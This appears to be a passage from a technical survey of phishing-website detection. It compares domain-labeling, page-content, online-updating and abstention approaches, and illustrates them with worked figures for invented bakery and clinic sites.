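COMAR first removes shared-hosting domains, but it missed some providers that were not on its list. De Silva, Nabeel and colleagues trained a model to recognise shared-hosting domains (*Compromised or Attacker-Owned*, 2021). They call a registered domain "public" if outsiders can create sites under it and "private" if its owner controls all the subdomains and pages. Their first model separates public domains from private ones, and further models separate compromised domains from attacker-owned ones.

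The order matters because a shared host can look like a hacked business site. A domain such as github.io is old, popular and full of legitimate content, so a system with only two categories might label it compromised and ask GitHub to fix a breach that hadn't occurred. WHOIS also has no records for the subdomains customers create there, as Unit 42 points out.

De Silva and colleagues applied their models to more than 800 million scans from VirusTotal, a service that checks addresses with many security tools. The scans ran from 1 August to 18 November 2019 and covered malicious websites in general, not just phishing. The models are "content agnostic", meaning they do not use the text or design of pages. This gives them a practical advantage over COMAR when a home page is offline or an attacker has replaced it.

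Public domains made up less than 1% of the registered domains that hosted malicious sites, but they held 46.5% of the malicious pages. Blocking whole domains would have affected many uninvolved customers. Of the malicious sites on public domains, 19.5% were existing customers' sites that attackers had broken into, so even closing the subdomain would punish a victim. De Silva and colleagues recommend blocking only the subdomain on public domains, blocking compromised private domains temporarily, and blocking attackers' own domains permanently.

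### What a more detailed label would change

Erfan uses three labels for phishing sites: attacker-owned, compromised and third-party platform. Her rules award points to each category and divide the total by the number of rules in that category, so that a longer list of rules has no advantage. Some rules compare a phishing page with archived pages from the same domain by counting their HTML tags, the codes that structure a web page. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of tags of type i on two pages, Erfan treats the pages as similar when

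Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ| < 0.1 × min(Σaᵢ, Σbᵢ).

Two pages with 200 tags each would count as similar if these differences added up to less than 20.

Suppose the bakery's site is in Google's index and the Internet Archive, and its archived pages resemble one another but not the fake bank login. The bakery's domain is also more than a year old, so it satisfies all five rules for a compromised domain. It satisfies none of the three scoring rules for an attacker's domain. If it uses no wildcard DNS record or certificate, it satisfies four of the seven rules for a subdomain on a third-party platform. With equal weights, the scores are 1, 0 and 0.57, so the bakery's domain is correctly labeled as compromised.

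The rules would probably misclassify the clinic's site if an attacker broke into it on 20 March. Even if Google had already indexed it, the domain would be new and might have no archived pages. It would then score 2/3 as an attacker's domain and at most 2/5 as a compromised one. Rules that use age to define compromise can't provide independent evidence that hacked domains are old.

The next table shows what a dataset could record with four labels similar to those the COMAR team assigned by hand. The addresses are invented, and in this example the clinic is on a blocklist by mistake.

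| Address | Ordinary label | Detailed label | What the label covers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `parcel-refund.example/pay` | Phishing | Maliciously registered | The whole domain | Suspend the domain |
| `orders.rosebakery.example/account/login` | Phishing | Compromised | The login page | Clean the site, then lift any block |
| `parcel-refund.freesites.example` | Phishing | Shared hosting | One subdomain | Close or block that site |
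| `hillclinic.example` | Phishing | Wrongly listed | Nothing | Remove the entry |

With the detailed label, a developer could safely extend the first address's verdict to other pages on the same domain, and would know not to do so for the bakery. The developer could also use the label to decide when to check again. The bakery's owners will probably remove the phishing page once they learn of the break-in, which would make its entry outdated. An attacker's domain has no legitimate site to restore, although someone else could register the name later.

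Establishing who controls each domain would also improve testing. Suppose attackers own 75% of the phishing domains in a test set, close to the 73% that Bayer, Benjamin and colleagues found, and the rest are hacked. A classifier that catches 98% of the attacker-owned domains and 66% of the hacked ones detects 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.66 = 90% overall. Someone who saw only the 90% would not know that the classifier misses about a third of the hacked domains. Developers who need only the ordinary phishing label can merge the detailed ones, but they cannot recover details that the dataset never stored.

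### A way to explain detections, not make them

COMAR starts with addresses that a blocklist has already reported. Its two possible answers are "compromised" and "maliciously registered", so it cannot call the clinic harmless. The probability that an address with features x is phishing on an attacker's domain is

P(phishing and attacker-owned | x) = P(phishing | x) × P(attacker-owned | phishing, x).

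COMAR estimates only the last term. Suppose it gives the clinic a 95% score for malicious registration because of its short history and small website, while the chance that the site is phishing at all is 0.1%. The probability that it is an attacker's phishing site is then 0.095%. A defender who ran COMAR on ordinary web traffic and treated the 95% as a warning would greatly overestimate the risk.

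Maroofi and colleagues present COMAR as a complement to systems that detect malicious domains, not as a detector itself. Its benefit is in helping people choose a better response after detection. That argument is reasonable for registrars and hosting companies, which mostly act on reports, but less useful for a browser, which has to decide whether to show a page before anyone has reported it.

Part of the method could still help before an attack, because a defender can find out whether a domain offers shared hosting without knowing that any of its pages are malicious. A phishing classifier could then ignore the age of github.io and classify the customer's subdomain separately. For private domains, developers could use the detailed labels to train a detector that treats an attacker's new domain and a hacked old one as different kinds of phishing with different evidence.

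The loss of registration data makes the approach weaker but still usable. Hidden names and addresses make it harder to connect domains bought by the same person, and the 2016 APWG survey used such connections as a sign. COMAR achieved its accuracy without names and addresses, and its successor can work without any registration features. Without this data, however, classification depends more on evidence such as the home page, which an attacker can copy from a legitimate site. Attackers would have a reason to copy one if domains that look hacked get a 72-hour grace period while others face immediate suspension.

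Knowing who controls rosebakery.example also doesn't reveal when an attacker has changed one of its pages. A defender would have had to examine the login page itself to notice the break-in before the page appeared on a blocklist.

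## The case for judging the page at the moment of the visit

Some defenders would examine the login page itself each time someone opens it and give little weight to earlier records of the address. They argue mainly that a domain's records can't reveal a break-in that leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a classifier uses only a domain's name, age and registrar, together called z. The break-in at the bakery left these features practically unchanged, so the classifier cannot distinguish the bakery's own login page from the attacker's copy of a bank's. Let q be the fraction of visits with features z that lead to phishing. If the classifier labels all these visits "phishing", it is wrong on a fraction 1 − q of them, and if it labels them all "harmless", it is wrong on a fraction q. Choosing between the labels at random gives an error rate between the two. Any rule that uses only z is therefore wrong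 on at least a fraction min(q, 1 − q) of these visits, however much correctly labeled data its developer has.

The attack on the bakery lasted 35 days. If its login page had 100 visits a day over a 100-day period that included the attack, 3,500 of the 10,000 visits led to phishing, so q = 0.35. A classifier that always labels the domain safe misses all 3,500, and one that always labels it phishing wrongly flags the other 6,500. The lowest possible error rate for a classifier that gives the domain a single fixed label is therefore 35%.

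In ordinary browsing q is much smaller. If one in 1,000 visits to old domains with the same features leads to phishing, the minimum error rate is 0.1%, but a classifier reaches it by passing every page and missing all the phishing. Flagging visits at random would not help. Flagging 20% of them, for example, would catch 20% of the phishing but also flag 20% of the harmless pages, raising 999 false alarms for each attack caught, compared with about 156 for the one-year age rule.

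Adding the page's content, w, removes this limit in the bakery's case. Visits that show the bakery's own form are never phishing, so q = 0, and visits that show the fake bank form always are, so q = 1. In both cases min(q, 1 − q) is zero. In general, the lowest possible error rate is the average of min(q(z,w), 1 − q(z,w)) over all visits, and adding a feature can never raise it.

This proves that better classification is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has achieved it. In 100,000 visits to old domains, 100 of them to phishing pages, a content check that caught 90% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would make about 1,009 errors. Passing every page would make only 100 errors, but the check would stop 90 attacks, with about 11 false alarms for each attack stopped.

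Page content is also useful when a domain has no history to check. Talampas (2026), in *One Phishing Kit, 29 Fake Banks*, traced 29 fake banking sites to one phishing kit, a package of web pages that attackers can reuse. The sites used disposable domains, and reputation services had little or no information about most of them when they first appeared.

### Matching the page to a brand and a domain

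The best-known form of page-based detection looks for a mismatch between the company a page appears to represent and the domain it is on. It has four steps:

1. The software opens the address in a browser, because scripts often build a page only after it loads, and saves a screenshot and the HTML.
2. It compares the logo or general appearance with a reference list of brands.
3. If it recognises a brand, it checks whether the page's registered domain is on the list of domains that the brand uses.
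4. It looks for a request for a password, card number or other credentials.

The software flags a page that shows a known brand and asks for credentials on a domain outside that brand's list. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) explains that appearance is a good place to start because brands seldom change how they look, and an attacker has to copy that look closely enough to fool people. By contrast, an attacker can easily change domains and can regenerate a page's HTML in minutes.

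On 9 March, the bakery's login page asks for a password but shows no brand on the list, so it passes. On 10 March, the page asks for a password and shows a bank's logo on rosebakery.example, which the bank does not own, so the software flags it. Neither decision uses the domain's eleven years of good history. The clinic's site passes on its first day because it doesn't look like any other company's. It could still cause a false alarm if patients had to enter a password next to a "sign in with Google" button, since the page would then show Google's logo on a domain Google does not own.

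Phishpedia (2021) matched logos, and PhishIntention (2022) added a check for credential requests. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (Song, Casas and Meo, 2026) collects published results for both on 10,000 pages from 2023, half of them phishing. Depending on the reference list, Phishpedia caught 37% to 78% of the phishing pages and PhishIntention caught 26% to 56%. With each system's best list, over 98% of its alarms were correct. The credential check made false alarms rarer but caused PhishIntention to miss more attacks.

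### Brands missing from the list

The wide range in those results shows how much brand matching depends on its list. If the attacker had copied the login page of a small credit union that wasn't on the list, the bakery's page would have passed. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) describes a detector that looks up a brand's legitimate domains and gives them to a language model as evidence. The model then doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training, which helps when an attacker puts misleading text on the page. But the lookup works only if the database is complete and up to date, and keeping it that way is expensive.

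Attackers can also choose more freely than before which company to imitate. Mascellino (2026), in *LogoKit Phishing Kit Screenshots Victim Sites in Real Time*, reports that one kit builds a separate page for each victim from a live screenshot of the imitated company's real website. That company could therefore be any firm with a website, including one too small to appear on a reference list.

Some fraudulent sites represent companies that don't exist. Help Net Security's *A $25 template helped scammers build hundreds of phantom bank domains* describes 838 sites for invented banks, 770 of which had login pages. A fraudster can tell a victim that their money is in an account there, and the site makes the story look real. Brand matching cannot detect these sites because there is no real bank whose domain can be compared with theirs.

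A page can also name a real brand without showing its logo. *PhishGen* (2026) used language models to generate phishing pages and found that 84.4% of the usable ones reproduced the brand's name in text, but only 18.2% reproduced its logo. Phishpedia flagged 15.5% of them. It did much better when the logo was present. One model reproduced Facebook's logo on 84.6% of its Facebook pages, and Phishpedia caught 87.5% of those pages. These were laboratory pages, so the 15.5% is not an estimate of how much real phishing Phishpedia would catch.

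### Detection without a list of brands

For a hacked site, a defender can compare the suspicious page with the rest of the site. Corona, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *DeltaPhish*, developed a system that does this, based on the observation that attackers usually leave a site's legitimate pages intact. It compares a page with the site's home page in 11 ways, including their links, images, titles and language. Most of the comparisons use the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in both:

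J(A,B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If the bakery's home page has 10 different links and its own login page has six, five of which are also on the home page, the index is 5/11, or about 0.45. If the fake bank page shares no links with the home page, its index is 0. The system also compares the shapes and colours in screenshots of the two pages and combines all the evidence into one score.

Corona and colleagues tested the system on 1,012 phishing pages and 4,499 legitimate pages from hacked sites. It caught more than 99% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the legitimate ones. When they altered phishing pages to evade it, it still caught over 70%. The bakery could run such a system on its own server and wouldn't need to know which bank an attacker might imitate. The system would be less useful on a domain that an attacker owns, where the phishing page may be the home page.

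Song and colleagues' SpecularNet works on any site and uses only the domain name and the structure of the HTML. It relies on the similar structures that pages built from phishing kits tend to have. HTML elements are nested, so a page forms a tree. SpecularNet discards the text and keeps the tags and attribute names. It combines information from the branches into a summary at the root, then tries to reconstruct the branches from that summary.

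Let ε be the average squared error of this reconstruction, and let y be 1 for phishing and 0 for harmless, as before. Part of the training minimises

(1 − y)ε − y log(1 − e^−ε).

For a harmless page, the loss equals the reconstruction error ε, so training reduces the error. For a phishing page, the loss is 2.35 when ε = 0.1 and 0.15 when ε = 2, so training increases the error. A page that the trained model reconstructs badly is therefore more likely to be phishing. A second, small classifier takes the pattern of errors as input, and SpecularNet averages the two resulting probabilities.

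Song and colleagues trained the classifier on 59,447 pages from 2021 and tested it on later ones. On the 10,000 pages from 2023, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 93.9%, compared with 95.4% for the best brand-matching system. Without the domain name, it scored 90.0%, so most of its success came from the HTML.

The team then collected 3,000 harmless sites from Cloudflare's popularity rankings and 3,000 phishing sites that were active on 19 January 2026. SpecularNet's F1 score fell from 93.9% on the earlier test set to 81.2% on these sites, a drop of 12.7 points that Song and colleagues describe as approximately 10%. The share of sites it misclassified rose from 6% to 19%. Some of the difference may be due to the test sets coming from different sources rather than to the years between them.

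The model still classified 81% of sites correctly after nearly five years, so some of what it had learned about phishing pages still applied. But the published averages imply that it wrongly flagged either about 15% or about 23% of the harmless sites. Even at 15%, it would raise about 14,600 false alarms in 100,000 ordinary visits, and more than 99% of its alarms would be wrong. It could not block pages on its own without retraining, which takes less than an hour.

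### Visiting the page as a victim would

Some pages show nothing suspicious until the visitor clicks a button, solves a puzzle or answers questions in a chat window. *TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) uses two AI agents, programs that a language model directs, to investigate such pages. The first agent operates a real browser on an isolated machine. It has a made-up identity and, where available, the message that contained the link, and it behaves like a customer who believes the message. Other software records the screen and network traffic.

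The second agent studies the recording without visiting the site. It checks the recording against a list of attack techniques and must cite evidence for each finding. This helps with hacked sites, where the evidence conflicts. If a convincing Microsoft login page appears on a business's hacked WordPress site, the domain's good reputation does not cancel out a separate finding about where the page sends passwords.

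The TraceScope team compared it with three older systems by picking a new address every five minutes and running all four on the same live page. The phishing addresses came from PhishTank's list of verified pages that were still online. The harmless ones came from popular websites and were not all home pages. The team scheduled 1,000 runs but could use only 708. In 236 cases the content had been removed, suspended or replaced since the address was reported, and in another 56 the older systems had captured only a loading screen. Almost all the lost runs involved phishing addresses, which fell from 531 to 241, while the harmless ones fell from 469 to 467.

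The 236 cases illustrate why people want to judge pages at the moment of the visit. The blocklist labeled them as phishing, but the phishing pages were gone. Leaving them out made the comparison of detection rates fairer, but also meant the test did not measure whether TraceScope would correctly pass a site its owner had repaired.

On the remaining 708 addresses, TraceScope caught 78% of the phishing, and 94% of its alarms were correct. The next-best system, PhishVLM, which uses a model that interprets images and text, caught 25%. The team also sorted 118 of the phishing pages by type, and the table gives the number each system caught.

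| Type of phishing page | Pages | PhishIntention | Phishpedia | PhishVLM | TraceScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates a brand's login | 76 | 4 | 23 | 24 | 56 |
| Little or no branding | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Seeks personal data or access to a cryptocurrency wallet | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Behind a puzzle or similar barrier | 12 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reveals its request after a chat or several clicks | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

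TraceScope did much better than the older systems even on ordinary brand imitation, which those systems were built to detect. Its agent still had trouble with puzzles. It sometimes misread an arithmetic question, and some servers kept presenting new challenges after it had solved the earlier ones.

In a two-week trial in early 2026, security analysts sent TraceScope 111 suspicious addresses from their daily work. Forty were already offline. Eighteen of the other 71 blocked the automated browser that the older systems used but opened normally for people. TraceScope caught 30 of the 46 phishing pages, and none of the older systems caught more than five.

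None of these tests shows how page-based detection treats new, small, harmless sites. The harmless pages for SpecularNet's January test and for TraceScope came from popular sites. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested such detectors against a collection of 451,000 phishing sites, but took their 2,500 harmless samples from the 1,000 most popular websites. The clinic's site should pass a brand check because it doesn't imitate any brand, but none of these studies measured how often sites like it pass.

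### Cost and delay

A browser has to decide within a fraction of a second whether to show a page. SpecularNet takes about 20 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while Song and colleagues report two to seven seconds for leading brand-matching systems. TraceScope's first agent can take up to 60 seconds, and an investigation typically costs $0.24. At that price, checking 100,000 visits would cost $24,000 and find about 78 of the 100 phishing pages. SpecularNet could process all 100,000 visits in about 33 minutes on one processor.

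Zhang, Reber and colleagues intend TraceScope for addresses that users have reported or that a faster classifier flags as suspicious, not for every visit. They estimate that a two-minute check by an analyst would cost $1.33.

Suppose a mail service used SpecularNet first and sent only the flagged addresses to TraceScope. If SpecularNet performed as it did in January 2026, with the lower of its two possible false-alarm rates, it would catch about 77 of the 100 phishing pages and flag roughly 14,700 addresses in total. Investigating them with TraceScope would cost about $3,500. If the two systems' errors were independent, about 60 phishing pages and 375 harmless ones would remain flagged, so about 14% of the final alarms would be correct, a much higher share than with SpecularNet alone. However, TraceScope could not catch the phishing pages that SpecularNet missed.

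The slower check also comes too late for some people. A customer who opened the bakery's login page on 10 March would probably have entered a password before a one-minute investigation ended. Only the fast check could have protected that customer, but the slower one could have led to a warning for later visitors.

### Pages that hide from scanners

Judging a page also assumes that the defender receives the same page as the victim. *The chameleon threat*, an August 2026 report by the security company Fortra, describes fake bank sites that looked offline when a scanner or analyst opened them directly but showed a login page to people who arrived from a search engine. Fortra says these attacks increased by more than 40% in the second quarter of 2026, but it sells protection against them and does not give the number of cases behind the percentage.

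*Bank Phishing Sites Show Fake 'Suspended' Pages to Evade Takedowns* (Arghire, 2026), published in November, describes more than 200 sites that showed phishing pages to first-time visitors and a false suspension notice to anyone who returned. An analyst who checked such a site twice could wrongly conclude that its host had closed it.

Attackers who hide phishing pages from scanners bring back the limit on accuracy that page content was supposed to remove. Suppose 1,000 addresses return identical "offline" pages to a scanner, but 20 of them show victims a fake bank. For a classifier that has only the scanner's copy, q is 0.02, and no rule can make fewer than 20 errors. The only way to make just 20 is to let all 20 attacks through.

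Fortra's answer is to make scanners browse as victims do, and TraceScope is based on the same idea. This makes it harder for a phishing site to hide, but Zhang, Reber and colleagues acknowledge that a site can still detect signs of their artificial environment. A more direct solution is to run the classifier in the visitor's browser, where it examines the page that the visitor receives. SpecularNet is fast enough for this. The browser would need to recheck the page as it changed, because a password form may appear only after several clicks.

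A check in the browser cannot help a mail filter that has to judge a link before anyone opens it. For the sites Fortra describes, the filter could use domain age instead, because attackers had registered the domains recently. If someone hid a phishing page the same way on the bakery's eleven-year-old domain, neither the domain's age nor the scanner's copy of the page would reveal it.

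## The case for updating the model, forecasting compromise and abstaining

In the fourth approach, developers build the classifier expecting both phishing and ordinary websites to keep changing. The classifier can use any of the evidence described so far, including domain age and page content.

### Learning from each new label

An online learning algorithm adjusts a classifier after every labeled example, without going back through the whole training set. Logistic regression, for example, estimates the probability p that an address is malicious from its features x and their weights w. When the correct label y arrives, the algorithm changes the weights to

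w_new = w_old + γ(y − p)x,

where γ is a small constant that sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose γ is 0.01, the classifier gives the clinic a p of 0.8, and a reviewer then labels the clinic harmless, so y = 0. The weight of every feature present in the clinic's address falls by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. If the address has 50 such yes-or-no features, their total falls by 0.4 and the new estimate is 0.73. A single label has a modest effect, but labels from hundreds of new businesses would greatly reduce the penalty for being new.

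*Identifying Suspicious URLs* (Ma, Saul and colleagues, 2009) tested this method and several others on a live stream of about 20,000 addresses a day for 100 days. A web mail provider supplied the malicious addresses from messages that users had marked as spam and people had then checked by hand. The harmless addresses came from Yahoo's web directory and outnumbered the malicious ones two to one. As each address arrived, the software looked up its registration dates, registrar, server location and other features, but did not download the page.

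New features kept appearing, such as the name of a marketing company that had registered 27 spam sites. The classifier had about 150,000 features on the first day and 2.9 million on the last. The most accurate algorithm, confidence-weighted learning, handles this growth by storing an uncertainty estimate for each weight. It makes much larger changes to the weights of rarely seen features than to those of common ones.

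The table shows the share of addresses that each method misclassified over the whole experiment. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible margin.

| When the classifier was trained | Algorithm | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on the first day's data | Support vector machine | 3.5% |
| Daily, on the previous day's data | Support vector machine | Just under 3% |
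| Daily, on the previous 14–17 days' data | Support vector machine | 1.8% |
| After every label | Logistic regression | About 1.6% |
| After every label | Confidence-weighted | About 1% |

At 20,000 addresses a day, the first and last rows differ by about 500 errors a day. Most of the fixed classifier's errors were malicious addresses it missed, and on some days it missed 10–15% of them.

Some of the improvement came from the better algorithm, not from more frequent training. To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues also ran the confidence-weighted algorithm with daily updates, and it made more errors than with continuous updates. When they restricted it to the features seen on the first day, it eventually did no better than the Perceptron, a much simpler online algorithm with an error rate of 2–3%. The classifier therefore needed to add new features as well as update its weights.

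The experiment shows the benefit of updating more clearly than how well the classifier would protect people. The malicious addresses came from email and the harmless ones from a directory, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. A directory would also contain few sites as new as the clinic's. The malicious group included ordinary spam as well as phishing, and it made up a far larger share of the data than such addresses do of normal browsing.

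### Retraining on a sliding window

Many learning algorithms cannot update after each example, so developers retrain them at intervals. With a sliding window of W days, the developer retrains the classifier each day, and the version used on day t learns from the data of days t − W to t − 1.

A short window keeps the data fresh but leaves less of it. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a one-day window held about 20,000 addresses and the longer one 280,000 to 340,000. The longer window produced far fewer errors, although most of its data was older. But a classifier trained only once, on the first 17 days, grew steadily less accurate, so fresh data still mattered. The team used as many days as would fit in 4 GB of memory, so it did not find the best window length. A developer today could keep much more data and would have to decide how much old data is useful.

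Dropping old data removes rare and seasonal attacks from the training set. If a fake login page for a small credit union appears twice a month, a 15-day window contains about one example. A tax-refund scam that returns every spring would be new to the classifier each year. The developer could keep a sample of each older kind of attack, but would have to check that each label still matched the page's contents.

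A short window also limits label ageing. The bakery's login page entered the blocklist on 12 March, so a 15-day window would have dropped that example before the end of March, more than two weeks before the owners repaired the page and the label became wrong. This works only if the developer dates each example by when it was first listed. A developer who downloaded the whole blocklist every day would keep adding the bakery until 9 June.

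### How updated models cope with sudden changes

In *Neural networks based ensemble classifier for phishing link detection* (2025), Gałka, Mrukowicz and colleagues tested whether updated models remain stable when the data change abruptly. They divided 2,564,973 records collected over 120 days into 12 consecutive ten-day periods, updated their models on one period at a time, and tested them on later data. They were most concerned about false positives, because a commercial email service may have to compensate customers whose messages it wrongly blocks.

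To detect changes, they used the population stability index (PSI), which compares how often a feature's values fall into different ranges at two times. If eᵢ is the earlier share in range i and aᵢ the later share, then

PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

Suppose half of all links were short and half long, and later 70% are short and 30% long. The index is 0.2 × ln(1.4) − 0.2 × ln(0.6), or about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is unimportant and one above 0.2 is a significant shift. The calculation needs no labels, so a developer can do it immediately, but it detects only changes in the features and would miss a rise in how often the same features indicate phishing.

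Nine of the 19 features often had values above 0.2. False positives also rose sharply in two periods, which Gałka and colleagues attribute to shifts in the data. The best single neural network went from 260 false positives to 904 at the first shift and from 493 to 1,296 at the second. Frequent updating does not guarantee stability, since one of the online learners, a passive-aggressive classifier, went from 35 false positives to 1,284 and then to 30,138 over the last three periods.

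Combining several models reduced false positives. The combination that Gałka and colleagues recommend averaged 115 per period, compared with 438 for the best single network. Another combination averaged 111, but it ranked the phishing link above the harmless one in only about 74% of pairs, compared with about 99% for the recommended combination. This second combination had no false positives in five of the 11 test periods, but that doesn't show it was good at detecting phishing, because a model that flagged nothing would also have none.

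The improvement is less certain than these averages suggest. Gałka and colleagues tried 7,904 combinations and chose the best by their results on the same test periods, which favours combinations that did well by chance. They also found no statistically significant difference between the recommended combination and the best single network.

Online learners can be very small. *Adaptive Phishing Website Detection Using Incremental Machine Learning* (Kulaglic and Al-Tarawneh, 2026) compared several on a public dataset of phishing websites. The most accurate reached 90.15%, and the smallest needed only 1.81 KB of memory. A browser could easily hold a model that small, but 90% accuracy would produce far too many false alarms in ordinary browsing.

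### Declining to decide

Updating takes time, and the classifier may encounter unfamiliar addresses before anyone has labeled similar ones. A developer can let it abstain then and pass the address to a person or a slower check. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) proposed such a method for classifiers of malicious software in *Transcend*. It compares new examples with the training data and can detect that a model is ageing before its accuracy has visibly fallen.

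The method first gives each example a nonconformity score, which is higher when the example is less typical of the class that the classifier has chosen. In a random forest, the score can be the share of decision trees that disagree with the verdict. The developer calculates scores for a set of calibration examples whose labels are known. If S is the set of calibration scores for the chosen class and α* is the new example's score, the conformal p-value is

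p = (number of scores in S that are at least α*) / (number of scores in S).

A low p-value means few known members of the class were as unusual as the new example. The classifier keeps its prediction if p is at least a threshold τ for that class, and abstains otherwise.

Suppose ten phishing pages used for calibration have the scores 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.18, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.41, and the threshold for p is 0.2. The classifier labels a new page phishing, with 12% of its trees disagreeing. Five of the ten scores are at least 0.12, so p = 0.5 and the label stands. The classifier also labels the clinic's home page phishing, but 35% of the trees disagree. Only one score is at least 0.35, so p = 0.1 and the classifier abstains. The clinic's page gets a second check instead of a warning that would drive patients away.

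Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) made the method faster and tested it more strictly in *Transcending Transcend*. The original version trains a new classifier for every training example, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. One of their versions, which sets aside part of the training data for calibration, took 11.5 hours. They also found that the 2017 test had combined two different collections of Android apps, which made the newer malware unusually easy to recognise as different.

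Their own dataset contained 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained a classifier on the first year and tested it month by month on the other four. They set the thresholds to maximize the F1 score on accepted verdicts while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration examples. Without abstention, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. With abstention, two of the three versions kept the F1 score of accepted verdicts above 0.8 for two years.

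The classifier would have missed all the malware among the apps that these two versions set aside, so abstaining prevented errors. However, the F1 score excludes harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes, so it does not show how many of those went to review unnecessarily. Barbero and colleagues also tried abstaining whenever the classifier's estimated probability was too low. This helped only slightly, because a classifier can assign a high probability to examples unlike any in its training data.

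The system set aside an average of about 26 apps a day, well below the 80 that a typical company can label, according to an estimate Barbero and colleagues cite. A phishing classifier that abstained on 15% of 100,000 web visits would leave 15,000 to check. At the prices the TraceScope team reported, those checks would cost about $3,600 with its AI agents or $20,000 with human analysts. A company that could review only 80 would have to limit abstention to 0.08% of visits. The 15% limit is therefore more suitable for addresses that users have reported than for every address they open.

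### Revising verdicts with rules

Developers can also correct some errors without changing the trained model. *PHISHREV+* (Sen, Ray and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds rules that can change a verdict from phishing to harmless. The main rule does so if the page contains descriptive information for search engines, such as keywords or an author's name. The phishing verdict stands, however, if the address is longer than 63 characters, lacks "www", or has its domain name in the page title.

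The last exception is surprising because legitimate sites often put their name in the title. Sen and colleagues derived it from their training data. Among pages that passed the other conditions, 82.6% of the phishing pages had the domain name in the title, compared with 56.8% of the legitimate ones.

The rules were tested with four classifiers on 2,286 addresses, half of them phishing. False positives fell from 41 to 39 for a support vector machine, from 47 to 46 for a nearest-neighbour classifier, from 62 to 61 for a decision tree and from 52 to 51 for a random forest. False negatives did not increase. The rules changed only five of the 9,144 verdicts, all on the same two addresses. The differences were not statistically significant.

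Looser rules had a larger effect but did more harm. The main rule without its exceptions reduced the support vector machine's false positives from 41 to 30 but raised its false negatives from 43 to 145. With all three exceptions, none of the 145 test pages that met the conditions was phishing, but the classifiers had already classified almost all of them as legitimate.

Sen and colleagues wrote the rules in a logic language that can produce an explanation for each change. Ordinary if-else statements gave the same verdicts, but the logic language makes it easier to add a rule. Applying the rules instead of retraining saved little time on this dataset. The rules took 0.3 seconds, while retraining took 7.7 seconds for the support vector machine and 2.9 for the random forest, not counting the search for the best settings.

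The test also split one dataset at random instead of training on earlier addresses and testing on later ones, so it did not measure how well the rules work on later addresses. The rules would not help with either of the invented sites. The clinic's address lacks "www", so they would not correct a false alarm there. The bakery's login page needed its verdict changed from harmless to phishing, and no rule can make that change.

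### What updating can and cannot repair

Updating works when the mix of attacks changes and the labels reflect the change. If a fraction q of the addresses with features x are phishing, their average label is q. When the model's estimate for them is p, the average update in logistic regression is γ(q − p)x, where γ is the learning rate. These updates move p towards q and average zero when the two are equal. If attackers break into more old sites, q rises for addresses with those sites' features, and updating raises p.

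A classifier that sees only the bakery's URL and domain records cannot detect the break-in, however recently it was trained, so its error rate still cannot fall below min(q, 1 − q). Abstention doesn't help either, because the page's nonconformity score is the same before and after the break-in. If the classifier classified the real login page as legitimate with high confidence, it would do the same for the fake one. Barbero and colleagues describe a similar problem with new malware that has the same features as harmless apps.

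Ma and colleagues' classifier could partly get around this because its features include host names. Once someone labeled the bakery's page as phishing on 12 March, the algorithm could give `orders.rosebakery.example` a high weight and flag later visits. That weight would work much like a blocklist entry, so the classifier would still miss the attack on 10 and 11 March and would keep flagging the repaired page after 14 April until it received enough harmless labels for that name. A small bakery might not appear among the harmless examples for a long time.

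The benefits of updating therefore depend on how quickly labels arrive and how accurate they are. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm received the correct label immediately after each prediction, whereas a blocklist may take hours or days to supply one. Even rare labeling mistakes matter when phishing is rare. If one page in 1,000 is phishing and reviewers wrongly label one harmless page in 1,000 as phishing, about half of all the phishing labels are wrong.

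Some systems avoid the wait by training on their own predictions. Barbero and colleagues tested one of these, DroidEvolver, on two years of Android apps. Its performance was fairly stable for about 20 months but deteriorated in the last four, because training on its own wrong labels led to further errors. A phishing classifier that missed the bakery's fake login page could similarly add the page to its training data as harmless.

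### Forecasting which sites attackers will take over

Some sites are easier to break into than others, so a classifier can estimate a site's risk before it is compromised. Soska and Christin (2014), in *Automatically Detecting Vulnerable Websites Before They Turn Malicious*, tried to predict which harmless websites would become malicious within a year. They used 444,519 websites with 4,916,203 pages. For the sites that later turned malicious, they used Internet Archive copies from before the change.

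The features included traffic statistics and the HTML tags on each page. Soska and Christin tried to remove the content that site owners had written, since a bakery's prices, for example, are weak evidence of how secure its site is. This left mostly the page template and traces of the software that produced the page, such as a tag naming a version of WordPress. Attackers often search for sites that run software with a known flaw, so such a tag can indicate a higher risk.

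Attackers exploit different flaws over time, so the system selected its features automatically from recent examples instead of using a fixed list. If attackers began to target a different version of WordPress, the tag for that version would become more common among sites that later turned malicious, and the system could start using it as a feature. The system also combined many decision trees trained on different parts of the data, so newer trees could reflect newer attacks.

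The classifier correctly predicted 66% of the sites that became malicious and wrongly flagged 17% of those that did not. If attackers took over a hypothetical 1% of sites in a year, then among 100,000 sites the classifier would flag 660 of the 1,000 compromised sites and 16,830 others. Only about 3.8% of the flagged sites would turn malicious, but that is about nine times the 0.4% rate among unflagged sites. Website software has changed since 2014, so the rates could be different today.

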